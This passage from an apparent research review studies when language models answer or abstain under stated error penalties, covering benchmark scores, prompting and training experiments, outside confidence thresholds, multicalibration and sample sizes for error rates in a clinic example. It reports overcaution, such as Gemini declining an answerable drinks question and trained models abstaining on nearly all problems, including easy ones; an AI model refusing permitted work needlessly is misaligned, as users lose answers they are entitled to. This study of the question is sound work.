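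Gemini 3.6 Flash came first with a score of 0.823, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730. Sol got 75.0% of the answerable questions right, against Gemini's 61.7%, but it refused only 62.4% of the questions that should be refused, against Gemini's 91.9%. These rates and the share of questions each model answered determine how often each outcome occurred.

| Outcome per 100 questions | Score for each | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
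|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 30.9 | 37.5 |
| Right refusal | 1 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Needless refusal | −2 | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | −*L* | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Answer to a question with no answer | −*L* | 4.1 | 18.8 |

Sol scores 66 points on the first three rows and Gemini scores 54. Sol made about 30 errors and Gemini made 12, so if the average penalty per error is the same for both, Gemini has the higher total utility whenever that penalty is above about 0.7 points. Most of Sol's extra errors were on questions with no answer. But Gemini was too cautious on the question about the two drinks, which it declined to answer although the text described both as cocktails.

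Accuracy was a poor guide to UtilityAUC among the other models too. MiMo V2.5, Qwen3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions right, but their UtilityAUC scores were 0.748, 0.757 and 0.820. GPT-5 got only 60.8% right but scored slightly higher than the newer Sol (0.735).

Turning on extended reasoning made four models better at answering and worse at refusing.

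| Model | Answerable questions right, off → on | Unanswerable questions refused, off → on | UtilityAUC, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high setting) | 61.3% → 76.6% | 78.5% → 62.5% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 85.6% → 68.4% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 84.9% → 76.4% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 57.6% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

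The gains and losses roughly cancelled for DeepSeek and Qwen, while Luna improved a little and MiMo got clearly worse. The comparison of 20 models kept reasoning to a minimum, so it is weak evidence of how Sol and Gemini would compare in the settings people use for hard questions. Prompt wording also affects the scores. In three of four models, adding the sentence about refusing raised UtilityAUC by more than the gap between Gemini and Sol.

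### How far to trust the prices

The share of questions with no answer has a large effect on the ranking. A program that refused everything would get half of UtilityBench right and average 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 per question. Based on the table of outcomes, Sol's average is lower than that if the mean penalty for its errors is above 3.9. The mean penalty over all questions is 5.1, so Sol may well have done worse than a program that never answers, and with answer-or-refuse scores its UtilityAUC would be lower too. If only one question in ten lacked an answer and each model kept its rates of success, Sol would have the higher average utility unless the mean penalty for an error was above about 5. A clinic would have to know how often its own patients ask unanswerable questions before it could use the published ranking.

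The rule for answering requires the size of the harm, which the weights don't quite measure. In a Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of two items' weights represents the odds that a judge will pick one over the other. The question about tremors has 13.6 times the weight of the question about drinks, so a judge comparing the two should call the first more harmful about 93% of the time. The harm isn't necessarily 13.6 times as great. If every judge agreed that a fatal error was worse than a mild rash, and that a mild rash was worse than a wasted minute, their choices alone couldn't show which gap was larger.

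To check the machine judgments, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students compare 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The two rankings correlated at 0.71. When the researchers shuffled the machine penalties among questions from the same source 9,999 times, no shuffle matched the human ranking as well as the original penalties did, so the agreement didn't come only from both groups rating medicine above trivia. This is good evidence that the models order errors much as people do, but it can't validate the sizes of the penalties. The students also weren't chosen for expertise in the consequences of errors, such as the effect of a wrong dose on a patient.

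Scoring each response as 1 or 0 discards information about the model's uncertainty. On a sample of 3,000 questions, ordering five models' responses by their stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.065. But even a perfectly calibrated model wouldn't get the best score this way. Suppose it is 95% sure of an answer where the penalty for being wrong, *L*, is 14.56, and 80% sure of another where *L* is 1.07. The expected utilities are 0.22 and 0.59, so the second answer should come first, but ordering by confidence puts it last. The grader could solve this by asking for the probability and combining it with *L* itself, so that the model would only need to report an accurate probability.

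The choice of *C* determines how much the benchmark rewards caution. Lei and colleagues recalculated the ranking for values from 0 to 64 and found only minor changes between 0.5 and 4. The changes were larger from 8 and substantial from 16 upwards. Gemini 3.5 Flash was near the top when refusals carried no penalty and fell as the penalty increased, while Sol rose. These calculations kept the models' responses fixed, but a developer who knew that refusals were heavily penalised could tell its model to refuse less.

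Using one value of *C* for all questions is also hard to defend once each error has its own penalty. If a patient asks about the clinic's first pair of drugs during the day, a referral takes a nurse two minutes, but at midnight it may leave the patient in pain until morning. Answering has an expected utility of −9.05, so the assistant should refer the patient unless the wait is worse than that.

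## Do language models answer more cautiously when errors cost more?

The clinic could also write its penalties into the assistant's instructions and leave the decision to the model. If the penalty for a wrong answer about two drugs rises from 5 to 200, an assistant with credence 0.95 that they are safe together should stop answering and refer the patient to staff. Its credence should stay at 0.95, because the penalty is not evidence about the drugs.

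When the penalty for errors rises, a model's stated confidence should therefore stay the same while the share of questions it answers falls. How far that share should fall depends on the model's credences. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9, so a model with credence 0.99 in each of its answers should still answer every question. A model that answers just as many questions after the penalty rises is making a mistake only if some of its credences are below the new threshold.

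### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran this test on ten models. They told each model that a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and "ABSTAIN" scored 0. Raising λ from 0.1 to 100 raised the confidence threshold for answering, λ/(1 + λ), from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

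The models' average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose, as should be the case for a good reasoner. But they also kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where, given their stated confidence, they should have abstained on most.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own decisions about when to answer with an outside rule, which gave an answer only if the model's stated confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). The table shows two of the models at penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a model that got everything wrong would score close to −1. Always abstaining would score 0.

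| Model and questions | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fitted the stated confidence | Score, model's own decisions | Score, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 0.86 | 16% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 0.95 | 42% | −0.063 | 0.007 |

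Judging by their own scores on Humanity's Last Exam, both models answered more than half of the questions incorrectly. The outside rule prevented most of the loss, but both models would still have scored higher by not answering any questions. Gemini gained less because its stated confidence was much too high, so the rule let more of its wrong answers through.

Most of the improvement came from declining to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the smaller GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was only 0.51, and the rule raised its score from −0.688 to −0.004, almost exactly the score of a program that never answers. On school mathematics, where the models were mostly right, the rule added at most 0.019.

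The wording of the prompt may explain part of the result. A request for the model's "best answer" came straight after the scoring, and a model might treat that as an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt with instructions for the models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low. Behaviour hardly changed, but this prompt still contained the request for a best answer.

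### Naming the reply "I abstain"

Dongsun Moon separated the effect of wording from the effect of stakes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), three from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated a threshold *t* and gave a score of *t* for abstaining, as in the version of the open rubric without negative marks. Some prompts also had an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 short factual questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

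| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At *t* = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, so the checkpoints became slightly less cautious as the rule became stricter.

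The extra line both mentions a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply. The mention seems to matter more, since asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Also, when 93% of replies are already abstentions, the rate cannot rise much further. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, so they had room to become more cautious, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

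A model that abstains on 91% of hard questions could still be following the rule, if its credences are low. Moon therefore used a consistency test that doesn't require knowing the credences. Suppose the clinic's assistant declines to give the opening time when the threshold is 0.5, but gives it when the threshold is 0.9. If it followed the rule both times, its credence would have to be at most 0.5 in the first case and above 0.9 in the second, and no single credence is both.

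Moon put 1,000 questions to the checkpoints at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the extra line, and counted the questions with such a reversal. Their share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints and averaged 13.5%. These figures depend heavily on what the grader treats as an abstention. When Moon counted only abstentions in a reply's first sentence, the share was 32% to 54% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3% for the rest. The stated threshold might also have changed a model's credence, which would explain the reversals but would itself be a mistake. An absence of reversals proves little, since a model that always abstains has none.

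### Telling the model its chance of being right

A model might ignore a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying an estimate on 50 questions. Each checkpoint received its own earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the rule. It then had to give the answer or abstain. With a probability of 70%, it should give the answer at *t* = 0.5 and abstain at *t* = 0.9.

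Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell between those two thresholds for stated probabilities of 60% to 85%, where the rule requires a change. Moon then subtracted the fall for 20%, 40% and 95%, where the rule requires no change. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The checkpoints averaged 0.037. A gradual response can score well below 1 even when it is centred on the right thresholds, but Moon's calculated example of such a response still scores 0.22.

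So a missing estimate can't be the whole explanation, though some checkpoints may have discounted the figure they were given. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.182. Two larger models scored much higher than the checkpoints even with the question present, with 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4. But when these two models had to decide about their own answers and could reply "I abstain", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

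### Models that responded in part

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a similar gap between doing the arithmetic and using it. They gave four-option multiple-choice questions to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stated the scores for right and wrong answers. Refusing always scored 0. With 1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 8/9, or about 0.89. Stating these scores raised the average result on graduate-level science questions only slightly, from −3.66 to −3.47, still far below the 0 that a model would score by refusing every question.

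In an extreme case, a right answer scored 0 and a wrong one −1, so a model had nothing to gain by answering. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble on four boxes, scored the same way, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

Wu, Tam and colleagues concluded that the models could reason about expected value but failed to combine that reasoning with answering a question and judging their own confidence. They therefore gave each of the three tasks its own prompt and passed the results from one prompt to the next. With the −8 penalty, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt hardly helped. Separate prompts also helped two reasoning models, raising o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from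 −1.41 to −0.23.

The separation hurt performance when the penalty for errors was small. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, even a random guess among four options has an expected score of 1.25, so a model should never refuse. The models still refused some questions, and their average score was lower than when the scoring wasn't mentioned.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got GPT-5 mini to abstain more often with a single prompt. The prompt asked for the model's confidence, listed the scores (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and added five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. Under those scores, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.7. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with this prompt, compared with 97%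 with a plain one. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess, which showed whether the withheld answer was right or wrong. The model withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and gave 81% of those it would have got right, so the abstentions were not random. But when Zong and colleagues changed the scores to extreme values, GPT-5 mini barely responded to the penalty.

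| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Chance of being right needed to answer | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.994 | 47% | 91% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.014 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Increasing the penalty a hundredfold barely changed the model's behaviour, although it should have abstained on nearly every question. A large reward for abstaining did have an effect, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers, earning 1 point for each when abstaining would have earned 40.

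### Why the results differ

GPT-5 mini rarely abstained under Wang and colleagues' prompt, even at a penalty of 100, but it abstained on 44% of questions under Zong and colleagues' prompt at a penalty of 1. The studies used different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but their prompts also differed. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for a best answer and gave no reward for abstaining, while Zong and colleagues' prompt rewarded abstaining and urged humility. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, with no scores, GPT-5 mini abstained on 71% of the PopQA questions and Llama-3-8B on 99.8%. Together with Moon's results, this suggests that models respond more to whether a prompt makes abstaining acceptable than to the size of the penalty for an error.

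The kind of model matters too. Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold *t* rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a program that always abstained. The larger models that Kumaran and colleagues tested also abstained more at higher thresholds, but didn't apply them accurately. Moon's small checkpoints neither abstained more nor applied the thresholds accurately. Size doesn't explain all of the difference, because Wang and colleagues found that several large commercial models answered at about the same rate as the penalty for errors rose.

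Having to work out the threshold from a penalty seems to hinder models only slightly. When Moon reworded the rule for *t* = 0.75 as a penalty of 3 points, models abstained 24% of the time on average, instead of 20%.

All the models in these experiments date from before mid-2026. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor Astra, on 194 questions from Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". When the right answer was among the options, Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, two Gemini models about 6%, three Claude models between 36% and 49%, and Astra 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average.

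Wilcox and colleagues stated no penalty for errors, so their results don't show whether the newer models respond to one. But two models from one company differed by more than 60 points in how willing they were to answer the same questions. If a clinic replaced Sol with Astra, its referrals might change far more than they would with any change in the stated penalty.

### What developers ask for

In ordinary use, nobody tells a chatbot how many points an error loses, so the developer's norms have to cover the case. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rank responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the Spec, models should also be more cautious and express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. Under Anthropic's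 constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. When a request might do harm, Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be.

Under these norms, an assistant should be sensitive to stakes, but the norms don't specify how high its credence must be before it answers. OpenAI's ranking, for example, places a hedged wrong answer below no answer, but the ranking would be the same whether the gap were 5 or 200.

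Under the norms, a model may also answer and say how sure it is, an option these experiments left out. It should also notice the stakes by itself. Wu, Tam and colleagues point out that a doctor's notes describe a patient's other illnesses in words, not as a penalty of 8. A model that ignores a numerical penalty might still react to the word "overdose", but tests with numerical penalties can't show whether it does.

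### Training a model to follow the penalty

If prompting isn't enough, developers can train a model on scores that penalise errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, this way on school mathematics. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering every problem would average zero, the same as always saying "I don't know", if the penalty were 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

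At penalties below the break-even point, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering at that penalty is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least 0.90, so the model should have kept answering the easy problems, but it learned a single policy for all problems. At a penalty just above the break-even point, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy improved during training until answering had a higher expected score than abstaining.

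A model trained for one penalty is also of limited use to a clinic that has several. One alternative is to vary the threshold during training and state it in the prompt. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) identify an obstacle to this. With a threshold of *t*, a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. Reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same question and strengthens those that score better than the others. If every reply is an answer, the −*t* is common to all of them, so a right answer beats a wrong one by 1 whether *t* is 0.65 or 0.85. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from questions where at least one of the sampled replies abstains.

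Researchers trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, three times each, and found no difference between the methods that was consistent across the repetitions. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the answer rate by 2.0 points in the model trained with varying thresholds in both prompt and reward, and by 2.2 points in a model whose reward had ignored the stated threshold. An earlier method, which drew a random threshold for each question before the averaged reward replaced it, had failed in much the same way.

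Moon tried direct imitation instead of rewards. Moon used each question's P(True), adjusted on questions with known answers, to work out whether OLMo 3 7B should answer at *t* = 0.5 and at *t* = 0.9, then trained the model to make those decisions. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at 0.5 and 0% at 0.9. It should have answered more at 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't seen in training.

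Training on four thresholds instead of two removed most of this problem. The new version answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions were inconsistent across thresholds on only 0.1% of questions. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered at least 93% of questions at 0.75. A patient might well give the clinic's assistant a similar instruction.

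Training worked better in other cases. After training with Moon's two-threshold method, Qwen2.5-7B had a positive score at 0.75, a threshold not used in training. The untrained model's score there was negative, but Moon ran the experiment only once. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models did better than an externally applied threshold.

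### Putting the threshold outside the model

An outside rule like the one Wang and colleagues used avoids the obstacles to training, because an ordinary program estimates the chance that an answer is right and gives the answer only if that estimate meets the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore never increase the number of answers. Whether those answers are worth giving depends on how accurate the estimate is.

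Moon used adjusted P(True) for the 12 checkpoints. At *t* = 0.5, the outside rule answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" prompt, the checkpoints had answered 7%, and 82% of those answers were right. The rule scored better than the prompt for all 12 checkpoints, mainly because it answered more questions. At 0.75 and 0.9, it answered 17% and 4%, and its average score was barely above the score for always abstaining.

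Moon got these results by adjusting the estimates on questions of the same kind as the test questions. When Moon adjusted them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then applied the rule to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had always abstained. The same P(True) value evidently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA. When Moon adjusted the estimates on PopQA and applied the rule to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious, which hurts the score less, and at a threshold of 0.5 it still beat the "I abstain" prompt.

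Terven and colleagues improved the estimate by training a separate copy of Qwen3-14B, which they called a *selector*, to judge whether a proposed answer was right. They left the answering model unchanged. The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The scores are small because a right answer earns only 0.35 or 0.15.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Answers that were wrong | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Answers that were wrong | Score |
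|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.2786 |
| Best of the four reinforcement-learning methods | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Outside threshold on adjusted P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Outside threshold on the selector's estimate | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |

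On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) rule and got fewer of them wrong. Training three selectors took under two hours, while training twelve models with reinforcement learning took nearly 24. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, every method did worse than answering nothing. The researchers had trained and adjusted the selector only on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open it still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.79), but its probabilities were too high for the thresholds.

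Marking errors may explain part of that failure. The marking program accepted only exact matches with a list, and a reviewer who checked 150 replies found 40 correct ones that it had marked wrong. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to 0 to distinguish from always abstaining in this experiment.

An outside rule lets the clinic's staff change the penalty for a drug error without retraining anything, but they would need marked examples of their own patients' questions. In Moon's experiment with OLMo 3, at a threshold of 0.75, the outside rule did worse than always abstaining when Moon adjusted it on 100 marked questions, but better with 200. At a threshold of 0.9, it did worse than always abstaining even with all 2,540.

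## Does good average calibration hold on high-stakes questions?

An outside rule protects patients only if the confidence it relies on is accurate for the questions where errors cause serious harm. Developers usually check a model's confidence with an average over all its answers, such as expected calibration error. Suppose the clinic's assistant states a confidence of 0.9 on each of 10,000 answers, and 9,000 of them are right. The assistant's calibration error is zero, but its answers could break down as follows:

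| Questions | Answers | Right | Share right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 8,950 | 90.4% | 90% |
| Consequential | 100 | 50 | 50% | 90% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 90% |

The routine answers are right 0.4 percentage points more often than stated. There are 99 times as many of them as consequential answers, so in the overall average they cancel a 40-point shortfall in the consequential ones.

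The harm from this miscalibration depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer to a consequential question loses 8 points and a right one gains 1, the threshold is 8/9, or about 0.89, so the assistant answers all 100. It expects to get 90 right and score 90 − 10 × 8 = 10 points, but it gets only 50 right and scores 50 − 50 × 8 = −350. With the 200-point penalty for drug questions, the same miscalibration would do no harm, because the assistant would refer every question to staff.

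Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give a real case in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. They estimated the chance that each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right, and calibrated the estimates within each topic. For computer-security answers with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average estimates for the two groups were almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%. These figures imply that the less accurate group made up about four in ten of the answers, so good average calibration can hide errors in a large group.

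### Calibration within groups

*Multicalibration*, which Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed as a measure of fairness, requires a system to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. Within each group, the share of right answers at each stated confidence must be close to that confidence. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. About 30% of all patients with a score of 0.3 may have the bad outcome, even though the score is too high for older patients and too low for patients from a particular clinic. The hospital can't simply correct the score for each group separately, because an older patient from that clinic belongs to both.

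A common method for achieving multicalibration repeatedly finds the combination of group and stated confidence with the largest error, counting both the size of the gap and the number of answers, and replaces the stated confidence with the share of those answers that were right. It stops when no large error remains. In the example, it would lower the confidence in the 100 consequential answers from 0.9 to 0.5. The average Brier score over all the answers would improve only from 0.0900 to 0.0884, so a developer watching that average would hardly notice the change. The assistant still couldn't tell which 50 of the 100 answers were right, because multicalibration doesn't require discrimination within a group.

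The guarantee covers only groups chosen in advance, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that the method can overlook others. For a clinic, race and language are obvious groupings to include. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that risk scores for managing patients' care had calibration errors that differed by race, which can lead to unequal access to care. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight families of language models in over 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and the other languages.

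Measured confidence can be too low on questions with more than one right answer, such as which painkillers a patient could take. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of right answers rose, the models were right more often but their measured confidence fell, because different right answers counted as disagreement. This underconfidence could offset overconfidence on other questions when calibration is averaged.

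Fedorova and colleagues also formed groups based on features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Another language model labelled the reasoning. Adding these groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, while calibration within topics stayed about the same.

### What calibration within groups costs in data

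*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares how much labeled data ordinary calibration and multicalibration require. To keep the error within ε, ordinary calibration takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², and multicalibration takes about 1/ε³, apart from slowly growing factors. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as much data for ordinary calibration and about 1,000 times as much for multicalibration. Ordinary calibration needs less data because a system can satisfy it by stating the same confidence every time, which multicalibration can rule out.

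The higher data requirement applies when the number of groups is allowed to grow as ε shrinks. For a fixed list of groups, the amount of data needed is again proportional to 1/ε², but the multiplier can be large. Ten overlapping groups can divide the questions into as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the system may have to learn the share of right answers in each.

The error measure in these results also gives less weight to gaps in rare groups, because it multiplies each gap by the share of all answers it affects. The 40-point gap in the example affects 1% of answers, so it counts as 0.004. A developer could keep a promise of multicalibration error below 0.01 without correcting this gap. Fedorova and colleagues' definition likewise allows larger errors in rarer groups. A clinic should therefore set a separate limit on the gap within the consequential group.

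Checking such a limit requires marked answers from that group, up to about 400 at each confidence level if the clinic wants to measure the share of right answers to within 5 points. If 1% of questions are consequential, a random sample would need about 40,000 questions to include 400 consequential ones. The clinic can avoid most of that work by deliberately selecting consequential questions.

A buyer or regulator may want to check a predictor that someone else trained. With a short list of named groups, they can check each one. Okoroafor proves that checking can be hard when there are too many groups to list, such as every group that a small decision tree could pick out from patients' records. For some collections of groups, even approximating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, although learning a multicalibrated predictor is feasible.

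### Calibration for decisions

Another approach requires accuracy only where it affects a decision. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) imagine a company that sells predictions about skin diseases to healthcare providers whose treatments and losses it doesn't know. A predictor is *decision calibrated* for a set of possible losses if users can correctly work out their average loss from the stated probabilities. This must hold whether they follow the decision rule that suits their own losses or one that suits other losses in the set.

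Decision calibration gives each user two guarantees. First, users know their average loss in advance, which helps a hospital that can't follow up every patient. Second, they can't lower that loss by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set. This is because their own rule has the lowest expected loss under the stated probabilities, and those probabilities give the true average loss for every rule in the comparison.

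For the clinic's assistant, with one penalty and referrals worth 0, the first guarantee requires only that the average confidence of the answers it gives equals the share that are right. Suppose half its answers have a stated confidence of 0.90 and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have 0.98 and are right 93% of the time. Both averages are 0.94. At a penalty of 5, the assistant gives every answer, and its predicted and actual scores are both 0.94 − 0.06 × 5 = 0.64 points per answer. At a penalty of 24, the threshold is 0.96, so it gives only the answers at 0.98. Its predicted score is then 0.50 points per answer, but its actual score is 0.93 − 0.07 × 24 = −0.75, because its confidence is calibrated on average across all its answers but too high on the ones it still gives.

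Limiting the decisions saves the most data when a prediction has many categories. Full calibration for seven skin conditions means that among patients given the same seven probabilities, the conditions occur at those rates. Even if the company rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 possible lists of probabilities, and it would need enough patients to check each list it uses. The number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. Zhao and colleagues prove that if users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and conditions.

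They tested their method on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images, with a classifier that was about 90% accurate. Before the correction, a hospital choosing whether to treat would usually have lost much more than the probabilities led it to expect. After the correction, the actual loss almost matched the expected loss. The method also narrowed the gap between expected and actual loss in a test with 500 randomly generated loss functions and three possible actions, though it improved the decisions only slightly.

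But the definition assumes that the loss doesn't depend on the question. The assistant that states 0.9 for everything and is right 90% of the time therefore passes whatever the penalty is, as long as the same penalty applies to all 10,000 answers, because its expected and actual losses then agree. It fails once drug questions have their own penalty. The clinic would have to require decision calibration within each group of questions that has its own penalty, and each group would need its own marked data.

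*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure of miscalibration equal to the most anyone could lose by trusting the stated probabilities, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is zero for the assistant's 10,000 answers taken together, but about 0.44 for the 100 consequential answers alone. The assistant would lose that much per consequential answer if a wrong answer lost just under nine times what a right one gained.

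### How many cases does a low error rate take?

Suppose the assistant answers *n* consequential questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is *r* and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* when *r* is small, the bound is about

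3/*n*

Even if 100 answers are all correct, the true error rate could still be 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 high-stakes cases with no errors, and more if it finds any.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 1 in 200 (the clinic's limit for drug questions) | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
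| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |

The assistant has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it makes one error in 1,000 answers, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake, compared with 74% if it makes one error in 10,000.

The cases must also be independent and resemble the questions patients ask. Three thousand rewordings of questions about 30 pairs of drugs are much weaker evidence than questions about 3,000 pairs. The marking must be more reliable than the assistant, since a reviewer who wrongly marks one answer in 500 as an error would make it impossible to demonstrate an error rate of one in 1,000. The clinic also needs this many cases for each group it wants assurance about.

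### Confident errors in different subjects

Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is no longer current, for confident errors on 532 yes-or-no factual questions from 11 subjects, including medical epidemiology. Okutomi counted an error as confident if the model put its chance of being right at 0.8 or more. One prompt forced the model to answer, another allowed it to abstain, and a third also told it to criticise its own reasoning first.

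| Prompt | Questions answered | Share of answers right | Right answers, of all questions | Confident errors, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 100% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 21.1% |
| May abstain | 42.7% | 74.4% | 31.8% | 2.8% |
| Self-criticism, may abstain | 57.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 6.4% |

When the model had to answer, well over half of its errors were confident. Allowing it to abstain removed most of them but also halved the number of right answers.

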